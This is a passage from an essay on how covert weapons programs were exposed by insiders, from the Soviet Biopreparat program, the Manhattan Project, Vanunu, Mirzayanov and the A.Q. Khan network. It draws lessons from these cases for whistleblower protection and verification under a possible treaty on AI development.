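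*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how news of the accident got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report in October 1979 and more details early the next year. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and learned that the defense minister had visited the city. National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception) had picked up signs of the accident months earlier, but the analysts looked at them closely only after émigrés had talked.

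This evidence persuaded American intelligence agencies but not everyone else. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, who doubted the second-hand reports. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge the evidence did not support. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States to support the meat story, and in 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence favored it. Some scientists added that even if spores had leaked, they could have come from permitted defensive research.

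Meselson changed his mind after leading teams to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he and his colleagues published in *Science* fifteen years after the outbreak, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. The outbreak killed many people in a large city, yet it exposed only one plant and revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

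In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. Britain and the United States already had many reports of suspicious activity. But according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), a history by a British weapons inspector, senior policymakers paid attention only after Pasechnik provided credible information about the nature and scale of the Soviet work. He could name institutes, describe their projects and explain how the civilian cover worked.

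The Soviet leadership responded by continuing to lie. According to Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 that the government admit it was still investigating Sverdlovsk and exchange some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea within a week. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who supervised the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the program. When Alibek brought over the draft reply to the protest, a deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

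### Visits, an admission and a second defector

British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare explanations. At Obolensk, the hosts closed parts of the main building, saying they were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said a sealed milling machine was for grinding salt. Kelly thought many of these explanations were false. The visits left the specialists more suspicious and showed that Pasechnik had described real places and equipment, but produced no confession.

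The admission came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so in an interview. Leitenberg thinks American pressure forced the admission. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. When asked why he had not spoken earlier about the weapons work there, he began by saying that nobody had asked him. His admission settled whether the violation had happened, which outside evidence had not done while the government denied it.

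Alibek left for the United States later in 1992. He had visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and concluded that the KGB's stories about a secret American program were false. Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek had helped manage the whole network and could describe production, planning and dealings with the military. Some of his evidence was weaker. He said the army planned to put anthrax on its SS-18 long-range missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the program, concluded that nobody completed or tested such a system.

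Credible exposure to another government came fourteen and a half years after the convention took effect in March 1975, and a public admission came after about seventeen. CISSM says that the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years, which fits a count from the 1971 decision to Pasechnik's defection. The program had tens of thousands of employees and outlasted Brezhnev and two of his successors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden computing facilities to yield few whistleblowers because they have few staff, but Biopreparat shows that a large staff doesn't guarantee an early whistleblower.

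### What the civilian cover hid and what it let out

A vaccine factory and a weapons factory use many of the same kinds of fermenters, so inspectors who found suspicious equipment still had to show what it was for. AI would pose a similar problem, since the same data center can train a commercial system or a prohibited one.

The cover also gave the Soviet and later the Russian government legal arguments. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, and in 1993 and 1994 Western teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the plants that interested the teams shared their locations with other suspicious organizations. Russia insisted on defining each site by its legal boundaries, and the visitors could enter the neighboring premises only if they gave up a visit elsewhere.

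Commercial secrecy caused trouble on the American side too. The agreement was reciprocal, so Russian teams visited two sites of the American drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly writes that the episode alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. A state that hides a weapons program inside an industry can therefore expect some help from honest companies abroad, because they also oppose foreign inspections.

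But the available information about the program, Zilinskas notes, comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, its civilian side, while the officers who ran the program have spoken or written about it only to deny it. The civilian institutes hired ordinary scientists, bought foreign equipment and sent some of their managers abroad, which is how Pasechnik got to France. The Ministry of Defense's three main laboratories had less need for such contacts, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that they were still closed to outsiders. Civilian cover made the work harder to recognize, but it also brought in more people who might reveal it.

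A nationalized AI lab could give a government similar cover by providing a plausible reason to own the computers, but it would also create possible whistleblowers, as Biopreparat did.

### No trials and a small bill

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia is known to have prosecuted any of the people who ran the program. Yeltsin promised to dismiss several of the generals responsible, but Leitenberg writes that they kept their positions. Yeltsin put one of them, Anatoly Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission that was supposed to end the program. Another, Yuri Kalinin, ran Biopreparat until 2001.

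The nearest thing to a domestic investigation took place in November 1992 at Pasechnik's former institute. Yeltsin ordered it after Britain and the United States protested about new information from another defector. A panel of Russian academics spent four days there and found nothing improper in the institute's current work. Kelly recalls that the foreign observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched.

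Russia has since made it a crime to reveal information about the old program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. As in Weimar Germany, the law threatens those who disclose the violation rather than those who committed it. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

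The Soviet Union faced few consequences when its program was exposed. Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter privately with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to CISSM, they wanted to settle it quietly and avoid weakening Gorbachev, who was facing food shortages, independence movements and, in August 1991, a coup attempt. The Allies had spared Stresemann in the 1920s for much the same reason. In both cases the other parties had good reason for restraint, since a nationalist or hard-line successor might have been worse. But a government that can count on such restraint has less to fear from detection.

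After 1992, American and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural facilities to civilian work, and Leitenberg credits them with securing access to the sites and assurance that the later work there was legitimate. But Russian negotiators stalled the visits agreed in 1992, which ended in 1996 without access to the military laboratories. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the United States declined in 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, which held up some American aid. This was a real penalty, but it came more than twelve years after Pasechnik defected and fell on a successor to the Soviet Union.

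The aid was probably a good way to shut down the civilian part of the program, but it weakened deterrence because a future violator could expect to be paid for stopping. The parties to an AI treaty would face the same trade-off if one of them confessed to a covert project. They might reasonably prefer to pay the researchers to stop while still punishing the officials who gave the orders.

### The Manhattan Project's 1,500 leaks

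Soviet repression may not be the only reason Biopreparat stayed secret for so long. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, offers a comparison from a democracy. It employed more than 100,000 people. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, drawing on the project's declassified official history, reports that security officers handled over 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

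Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. According to the official history, security rested mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, not on fear of punishment.

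The officers missed the leaks that mattered most. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 claim that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. But two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in 1949. Both men acted mainly from communist conviction. Fuchs later went to prison in Britain, but the United States never charged Hall.

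Most Americans learned of the Manhattan Project only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. Harry Truman received his first full briefing that April, after becoming president. By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports for years. A democracy had kept a state program secret from its public and most of its legislature while leaking badly to a rival.

The comparison is limited because American officers counted every careless remark they found, while nobody outside Russia can count the cases the KGB found. The Manhattan Project also lasted only a few years, broke no treaty, and hired foreign scientists in a hurry. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of a workforce is a poor guide to who will learn its secrets. In both programs, information reached a foreign government because insiders chose to share it. Fuchs and Hall wanted to help the Soviet Union, and Pasechnik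 was willing to go to Britain.

### Telling a rival and telling the public

A leak to a rival government and a leak to the public affect treaty deterrence differently. A rival's intelligence service can question an insider for months, compare the answers with satellite images and protect the source. Pasechnik's debriefing produced far better evidence than the newspaper stories about Sverdlovsk, some of which claimed about a thousand deaths. In the earlier formula, this kind of leak mainly raises p, the chance of detection good enough to act on. But the rival government then decides alone whether to act, and in 1990 Britain and the United States decided to keep the matter quiet.

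A public leak is easier to deny and harder to check. The Soviet Union maintained its meat story for over a decade, with some help from honest scientists who doubted the American account. But publicity can make silence awkward for the other parties. It informs legislators, voters and smaller treaty members that have no spies, so it may raise q, the chance that a detected violation brings a penalty. This effect can be modest when the other governments have already decided to be lenient, as it was after the German exposures of 1926.

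An insider could get some of both effects by reporting to a treaty body that had to inform every party, so that no single government could suppress the report. The convention had no such body, and Pasechnik's only realistic choices were a foreign government, a foreign newspaper or silence.

Fuchs and Hall gave away the weapon's design as well as the news of its existence. If spies did the same to a covert AI project, the violator would lose much of its lead. In Gan's model, that lowers T, the payoff from a successful secret advance, and so makes cheating less attractive. But the leak would also give a second country the prohibited technology, which a treaty is meant to prevent. The people running a treaty's whistleblower channel should therefore ask for evidence that a project exists, such as its location, staff and computing power, and refuse its code and models.

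None of this deters a government that doesn't expect to be caught. The Manhattan Project's security officers believed they had stopped the spies. Zilinskas writes that one reason for the Soviet decision of the early 1970s was that the program would probably stay secret, and for nearly two decades that judgment looked correct. Keeping Pasechnik's evidence private protected negotiations with Gorbachev, but it also kept other governments considering a secret program from learning until 1992 how much one defector could reveal.

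## Mordechai Vanunu and Vil Mirzayanov, insiders punished by their own states

Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed Biopreparat, defected while abroad and lived in Britain until his death. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, and Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, gave secrets to newspapers and were arrested by their governments. Vanunu served 18 years in prison and still cannot leave Israel. Mirzayanov spent a few weeks in custody before the case against him collapsed. Both men revealed what a state weapons program was hiding, as an insider in a covert AI project would, though neither exposed a breach of a treaty then in force.

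### Vanunu's photographs

Vanunu started work in 1976 at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near the town of Dimona. He was a technician in Machon 2, an underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs. While working there, he studied at the university in Beersheba, where he came to oppose Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984. He kept his job, smuggled in a camera, took more than 60 photographs, and left the center in October 1985.

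The next year, in Sydney, a freelance journalist persuaded Vanunu that the story was worth a lot of money and offered it to the London *Sunday Times*. Vanunu has always said that he acted from conscience and wanted to start a public debate. The paper, which had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, questioned him for four weeks and showed his evidence to nuclear scientists. One of them, Frank Barnaby, found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted for the plant matched the amounts of plutonium he described.

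The Sunday Times published *Revealed* on 5 October 1986. Scientists calculated from Vanunu's figures that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Dimona was producing 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Its builders had put the extraction plant beneath a little-used building, which hid it from spy satellites and from the inspectors who visited in the 1960s.

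Hall thinks the information was not new to informed people in Britain and the United States, who already believed that Israel had the bomb. But the scale surprised the experts the newspaper consulted. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that this report, unlike earlier ones, also had an identifiable source. A government can dismiss an anonymous rumor more easily than a named technician with photographs.

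Israel was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. The secret Vanunu exposed was therefore not a treaty breach. No treaty body could demand an inspection based on his evidence, and the United States, Israel's main ally, did not cut off its aid.

### Abduction, trial and the years since 2004

The Israeli government knew about Vanunu weeks before the article appeared. The freelance journalist had approached the Israeli consulate in Sydney, hoping for a reward. In early September 1986 security officers visited one of Vanunu's brothers in Beersheba, urged him to dissuade Vanunu, and made him sign a promise to keep the visit secret. Later that month the *Sunday Times* showed some of the photographs to the Israeli embassy and asked for comment. The weeks of checking made the story credible, but they also gave Israel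 time to find him. Any treaty body that received a whistleblower's evidence would also need time to check it, and would have to protect the person before it knew whether the evidence was true.

Israel's leaders did not want a quarrel with Britain, so they arranged for Vanunu to leave the country. An agent of Mossad, the Israeli foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist called Cindy and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. On 30 September her colleagues drugged him there and put him on a ship to Israel. He was still at sea when the article came out.

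According to Amnesty International (2021), Israel did not officially acknowledge holding Vanunu until 9 November, and his family first saw him in December. By then he had apparently confessed under interrogation. He let the public know that he had been kidnapped in Rome by writing it on his palm and pressing his hand against the window of the van taking him to court. The military censor still delayed publication of some details for 20 hours, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Note on Hand Told of Israeli Nuclear Worker's Kidnaping*.

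Vanunu's trial opened behind closed doors in August 1987, although he had asked for an open court. The Attorney General refused Amnesty's request to send an observer, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Vanunu's Brother to Ask Britain for Political Asylum*. In March 1988 the judges convicted Vanunu of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent the first eleven in solitary confinement, in a cell that Right Livelihood's *Mordechai Vanunu* describes as three meters by two. An Israeli member of parliament said that the security services, not a court, had ordered his isolation.

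Vanunu's brother Meir gave up a law career to campaign for him abroad. *Letter from Prison* (Ramsay, 1988) says Meir could not return home because he faced a long jail term for violating state secrets by talking about the kidnapping. He sought asylum in Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

Vanunu left prison in April 2004 after serving his full sentence, so the restrictions that followed were not parole conditions. The authorities had considered holding him without trial, but Amnesty International (2010) reports that the Attorney General rejected this as illegal. They used a renewable military order instead. Under its terms, as listed in Amnesty International's *Vanunu case*, he may not leave Israel, enter an embassy, or come within 500 meters of a border, harbor or airport, and he needs permission to speak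 to foreigners. In 2010 he went back to prison for eleven weeks, again in solitary confinement, for speaking to foreigners and trying to attend Christmas Mass in Bethlehem. In 2015, after he gave an interview to Israeli television, police put him under house arrest for a week and banned him from the internet. Amnesty International protested in *Israel should drop latest ludicrous charges against nuclear whistle-blower*.

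Israel's courts have repeatedly upheld the restrictions. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* describes one ruling in which the judges found, based on material shown to them, that he still knew dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them. Vanunu says he told everything in 1986. Outsiders cannot check the judges' material, but it is hard to believe that a technician who left in 1985 still knows much that would help an enemy. The restrictions make more sense as a warning to other employees, or as a way to stop him from drawing attention to weapons that Israel does not officially acknowledge.

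In July 2024 Vanunu wrote that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year. In September 2026, forty years after the abduction, Hall reported that Israel still would not let him leave. Norway and Sweden had rejected his asylum requests because he applied from outside their territory, and Norwegian government papers released in 2008 show that Norway also meant its refusal as a friendly gesture to Israel. An AI treaty that offered whistleblowers asylum would have to let them apply from inside the country they wanted to leave.

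### Mirzayanov and the secret list

Vil Mirzayanov headed the counterintelligence department of the main Soviet institute for developing chemical weapons. The department's tasks included testing the surroundings of the institute's plants for traces that foreign spies might detect, and he found toxic substances there at 80 times the maximum safe concentration. He also knew about Novichok, or "newcomer", a new class of nerve agents that his colleagues had been developing since the 1970s. Some were reportedly several times as lethal as VX, the most toxic nerve agent in Western arsenals. Others were binary weapons, made by combining two less dangerous ingredients shortly before use, and these could pass as ordinary industrial chemicals.

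Negotiators in Geneva were then finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mirzayanov concluded that Soviet generals were publicly supporting the ban while preparing to keep a weapon that inspectors would not recognize. He published a first article in a Moscow newspaper in the autumn of 1991. Few people abroad noticed it, and the KGB, in turmoil after the failed coup that August, did not arrest him. The institute dismissed him a few months later.

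In September 1992 Mirzayanov tried again, with the chemist Lev Fyodorov, in the weekly *Moskovskiye Novosti*. They also gave the story to the *Baltimore Sun* so that it would come out even if the Russian article was suppressed. They published no formulas. The convention had not yet opened for signature and took effect only in 1997, so Mirzayanov, like Vanunu, had not revealed a breach of a treaty in force. But he had warned the other governments about a weapon that Russia was about to promise not to have.

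Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992, accused him of revealing state secrets, and took him to Lefortovo prison in Moscow. The rules that defined those secrets were also secret, and some were newer than the articles. He had to defend himself against rules that he could not have read when he wrote, and that his lawyer could not freely discuss.

The investigators needed to prove that the secrets were real, so three scientists confirmed that the institute had made Novichok agents. Ossietzky's prosecutors had also confirmed a secret by prosecuting its disclosure in 1931. The Russian case had a further weakness because the newspaper article contained no chemical formula, and any poison names or test site locations in it had already appeared in the Soviet press. The journalist Yevgenia Albats wrote that the real secret was that the generals had lied to foreign governments and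 to their own citizens.

Mirzayanov's closed trial began in January 1994. A month earlier, Russia had adopted a constitution that barred the authorities from applying unpublished rules affecting people's rights. Mirzayanov refused to take part in a trial based on such rules, and the judge sent him back to jail. In February the court returned the case to the prosecutors for more work, and in March they dropped it. He emigrated to the United States the next year.

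### Why Russia gave up and Israel did not

American scientists and members of Congress campaigned for Mirzayanov, and the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Pickering, publicly criticized the prosecution. Russia had reason to listen because it wanted American money to help destroy its chemical weapons. Yet foreign attention had started with the *Baltimore Sun* article and did not prevent either of his arrests. Politics at home probably mattered at least as much. Russian newspapers could defend Mirzayanov, and the new constitution gave prosecutors a legal reason to drop the case, without which they might have had to admit that they were giving in to foreigners.

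Vanunu also had supporters abroad, including scientists and Amnesty, but few governments supported him. Israel's allies mostly preferred not to discuss its nuclear weapons, and many Israelis regarded him as a traitor. A whistleblower's safety therefore depends partly on whether foreign governments find the disclosure convenient. American officials welcomed Mirzayanov's case against secret prosecutions in 1994 but were less receptive to the chemical details he disclosed. In 2008 he published the structures of Novichok agents in a memoir, and a leaked State Department cable from the following year instructed American diplomats not to start conversations about the book. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add these agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals until 2019, a year after Russian agents used one in Salisbury, England. Governments that wanted to preserve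 an AI treaty might likewise put little effort into protecting an insider who reported a covert project.

### Thirty whistleblowers, and the people who stayed silent

Two cases are too few to say how common such treatment is. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), written to help governments design a reporting office for AI, examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and almost three quarters are American. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

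Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Seventeen people certainly did, and the record is unclear for another three. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms. Four people received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies, so serious intimidation is not confined to states. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Only 27 percent had a financial motive, but few of the whistleblowers had access to a program that paid rewards.

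The wrongdoer was a government body in 43 percent of the cases and a business in 53 percent. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, appears three times. State secrecy does not silence everybody. But Beri and Baker do not report retaliation separately for governments and companies, so their results do not show which treats whistleblowers worse.

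They also cannot show how likely an insider is to speak. That probability is the number of people who reported a violation divided by the number who knew about it, and a list of known whistleblowers supplies only the first number. A list of 30 is consistent with half of the insiders reporting, if 30 others stayed silent, or about one in a thousand, if 30,000 did. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation and tried to reduce it by noting what they could find about colleagues who kept quiet.

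The people missing from the list also make its other percentages harder to interpret. Most known whistleblowers had moral motives, but perhaps most of their silent colleagues had moral objections too, and fear or family obligations stopped them. The retaliation rate could be too high, because punished whistleblowers make better stories and may be more likely to become famous. It could also be too low, because the most frightening employers may deter their staff so well that none of them appear on the list.

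Historians know at least roughly how many people stayed silent at Biopreparat and Dimona. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet program before Pasechnik defected, although many did not know its purpose. Dimona was large enough to lay off some 180 workers in November 1985 alone, and had been making bombs for about twenty years by then. Vanunu is the only employee known to have taken evidence of this to a newspaper. These programs are also a biased sample, because historians can count the silent staff only after somebody has revealed the program.

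### What an employer can do, and what a government can do

A company can fire an insider, tell other employers not to hire the person, and sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. It can also threaten to withhold money it owes its staff. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to cancel their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars, if they refused. It abandoned the practice within days of the public learning about it. Such threats can silence people, but the company has to enforce them in courts it does not control, and lawmakers can void the agreements.

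A government can dismiss people, as a company can, but it also has powers that companies lack. It can imprison people and stop them from leaving the country after their release. Vanunu's travel ban has now lasted longer than his prison sentence. A government can also close the trial, keep the evidence secret and classify the rules, as Russia did with Mirzayanov. It can threaten relatives, who may never have signed a confidentiality agreement, and it can seize people abroad, as Israel did with Vanunu in Rome. Some companies have harassed their critics' families too, but a company that does so risks a police investigation.

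A government can punish an insider more quietly by revoking their security clearance, the official permission to see classified information. An engineer whose work is all classified cannot do the job without a clearance, and other employers in the field cannot use that engineer on classified projects either. The government doesn't have to prove a crime, or even say publicly that the person did anything wrong.

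Nationalizing an AI lab would therefore change its employees' legal position immediately, even if their work stayed the same. Before nationalization, an engineer who told a journalist about a dangerous training run might have faced a lawsuit and lost some shares. Afterward, the same disclosure could be a felony. The government could also make disclosure subject to these penalties without buying the company, by classifying its research under a contract.

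Rewards and legal protection can offset much of what a company can do to someone who speaks out. A large enough payment might compensate an engineer for a lost career, but few people would accept eleven years in solitary confinement at any price. The moral motives that Beri and Baker found would remain in a state project, and they may be the main reason anybody would speak. But governments can weaken those motives by hiring people who believe in the project and telling them the rival is cheating, as the KGB told the scientists at Biopreparat.

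### American law on classified AI work

No American whistleblower statute was written for classified AI projects, so staff on those projects have to rely on the general laws for secret work. These laws let them report to certain officials inside the government, but not to the public, a foreign government or a treaty body.

The main threat to insiders who go outside official channels is the Espionage Act of 1917, under which an unauthorized disclosure of defense information can bring up to ten years in prison for each count. Giving such information to a foreign government to help it can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public interest. Beri and Baker's sample includes Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, and Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor. Both leaked anonymously, but investigators identified them.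 Manning was sentenced to 35 years and served about seven before President Obama shortened her sentence. Winner received more than five years for leaking a single document.

The lawful channels depend on the employer. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, most civilian federal employees may take classified evidence of lawbreaking to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The act does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. Congress created a separate channel for their staff and contractors in 1998. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Other statutes cover soldiers and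 the employees of defense contractors.

If an intelligence program violated a treaty that Congress had written into criminal law, the violation would probably qualify as an urgent concern. A warning that a lawful AI project was dangerous might not qualify, because the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Officials can also withhold a complaint from Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress at first, after Justice Department lawyers told him it did not meet the definition. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

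Federal law forbids reprisals against people who use these channels, including revoking their clearances. But for intelligence employees, the law leaves enforcement to the President, who would also be responsible for a covert AI project. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board reviewing a dismissal could not examine the reasons for denying a clearance, and judges have been reluctant to do so since. Inspectors general are more independent than ordinary officials, but the President can remove them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen, including the Defense Department's.

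The main federal proposal on AI whistleblowers is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI. It would therefore cover reports about some lawful but dangerous projects that the intelligence channel might reject. But as introduced, the bill is aimed at private employers and creates no new way to report classified information. An engineer at a private lab with a secret government contract would still have to find someone cleared to hear the details. California's law has the same problem, since the state's Attorney General has no general right to receive federal secrets.

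In the law that implements an AI treaty, Congress could close part of this gap by authorizing insiders to give the treaty body limited facts about a prohibited project, even if those facts are classified. Insiders could then lawfully report their own government's violation to another party, which the Reichsgericht refused to allow in 1928. An administration planning to cheat would have strong reason to oppose the exception, so the exception's supporters would do best to get it into the law when the treaty is ratified.

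## The A.Q. Khan network and the governments that kept it out of court

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with technology for making bomb fuel and never went to prison, while Mordechai Vanunu served 18 years for describing a nuclear weapons program to a newspaper. Most of Khan's suppliers were private businessmen, whom prosecutors could in principle have charged. Yet the Dutch, Pakistani and Swiss governments all dropped, blocked or weakened cases against members of the network, even though the Dutch and Swiss had no stake in its sales.

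### What Khan took from Amsterdam

From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering firm that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Urenco raises this share with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in cascades. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, so anyone who bought or sold parts for them could claim a civilian purpose.

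Khan translated documents on a German centrifuge, the G-2, and did metallurgical research for a highly secret Dutch one, the 4-M. In *Project Butter Factory*, a study of Khan's main Dutch supplier, Slijper (2007) considers the 4-M work the clearest evidence that Pakistan obtained the most advanced enrichment technology of the time. In 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, Khan reportedly wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services.

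Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan at FDO, saw sensitive documents at Khan's home and warned his superiors. They did not listen, and Veerman later lost his job. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority did not recognize what Veerman had done until 2020. After Khan behaved suspiciously at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975, FDO moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan that December.

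In 1976 the Pakistani government founded an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and Khan ran it for the next 25 years. He had designs but few of the parts, so he bought parts from European companies. Van Doorne's Transmissie, a Dutch manufacturer, exported 6,200 tubes of special steel between 1976 and 1979. Its managers believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but a court let the company off in 1984 because nobody could prove that it had developed them specifically for that purpose, as the export law required. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had known about the deal from the start.

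Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from university, arranged many of the purchases. Dutch officials warned him in 1980 that some goods needed an export license. He later told a court that he had carried on because he was short of money, and that he had realized he was risking "a possible fine". In 1985 a court sentenced him to a year in prison for illegally exporting an oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals. An appeals court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine of about €9,000.

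Officials had more success with ordinary companies. They warned the electronics company Philips and several smaller firms not to deal with Slebos, and these firms stopped. Philips had a reputation to lose, whereas Slebos made his living from Pakistani orders. Before it stopped, Philips had sold equipment worth about €364,000 through one of Slebos's front companies, and neither the Dutch nor the British authorities took action against it. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998.

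### A centrifuge plant made in several countries

In the second half of the 1980s Khan began to sell as well as buy. Iran received drawings and parts for centrifuges, and North Korea later received centrifuges. Libya placed the largest order. The Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), a judgment of Switzerland's federal criminal court, reconstructs that order from inspectors' reports. Libyan envoys met Khan in January 1984, but serious deliveries started only in 1997, with 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two examples of a more advanced model and ordered 5,000, an order it later doubled. Large quantities of parts began arriving in December 2002, but without rotors the Libyans couldn't assemble them into working machines.

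No single company made the whole plant. Khan dealt with the customer and supplied the designs, and B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, passed the orders to workshops in several countries. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, estimate that more than 50 key people took part.

| Participant | Work for the Libyan order | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistan | Designs, customers, first centrifuges | Pardon, followed by five years of house arrest |
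| B.S.A. Tahir, Dubai and Malaysia | Orders, payments, coordination | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner, Switzerland | Valves, test equipment, training of Libyan technicians | Convictions under a plea agreement in 2012 |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | System for feeding gas into the plant and removing it | Five and a half years in prison, of which he served two |
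| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Construction of Lerch's system | Suspended sentences, mostly house arrest |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | Centrifuge parts made to order | No prosecution |

This arrangement protected the participants legally as well as practically. Each workshop made items that had other uses, and the workers could say they didn't know where the items were going. Urs Tinner told German investigators that he had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan until a trainee let slip that he lived in Libya. SCOPE's parent company denied any wrongdoing.

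American and British intelligence agencies had been following the network for some time before the authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German cargo ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, on 3 October 2003. It was carrying falsely declared aluminum tubes and other parts that could have been used in 2,208 centrifuges. Officials seized most of them in an Italian port, but the parts they missed reached Libya on the same ship. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programs. Inspectors then gained access to equipment, documents and people who could name the suppliers.

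### The Dutch case and the CIA

Ruud Lubbers was the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994. In August 2005 he told the investigative radio program *Argos* that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan. The first request came in 1975, when Khan's behavior had aroused suspicion, and the second in 1986, when he was using Dutch territory to buy nuclear components. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), the agency wanted to learn more about his activities. Lubbers summed up its attitude as "give us all the information, but don't detain him". He recalled thinking of the matter as "American business".

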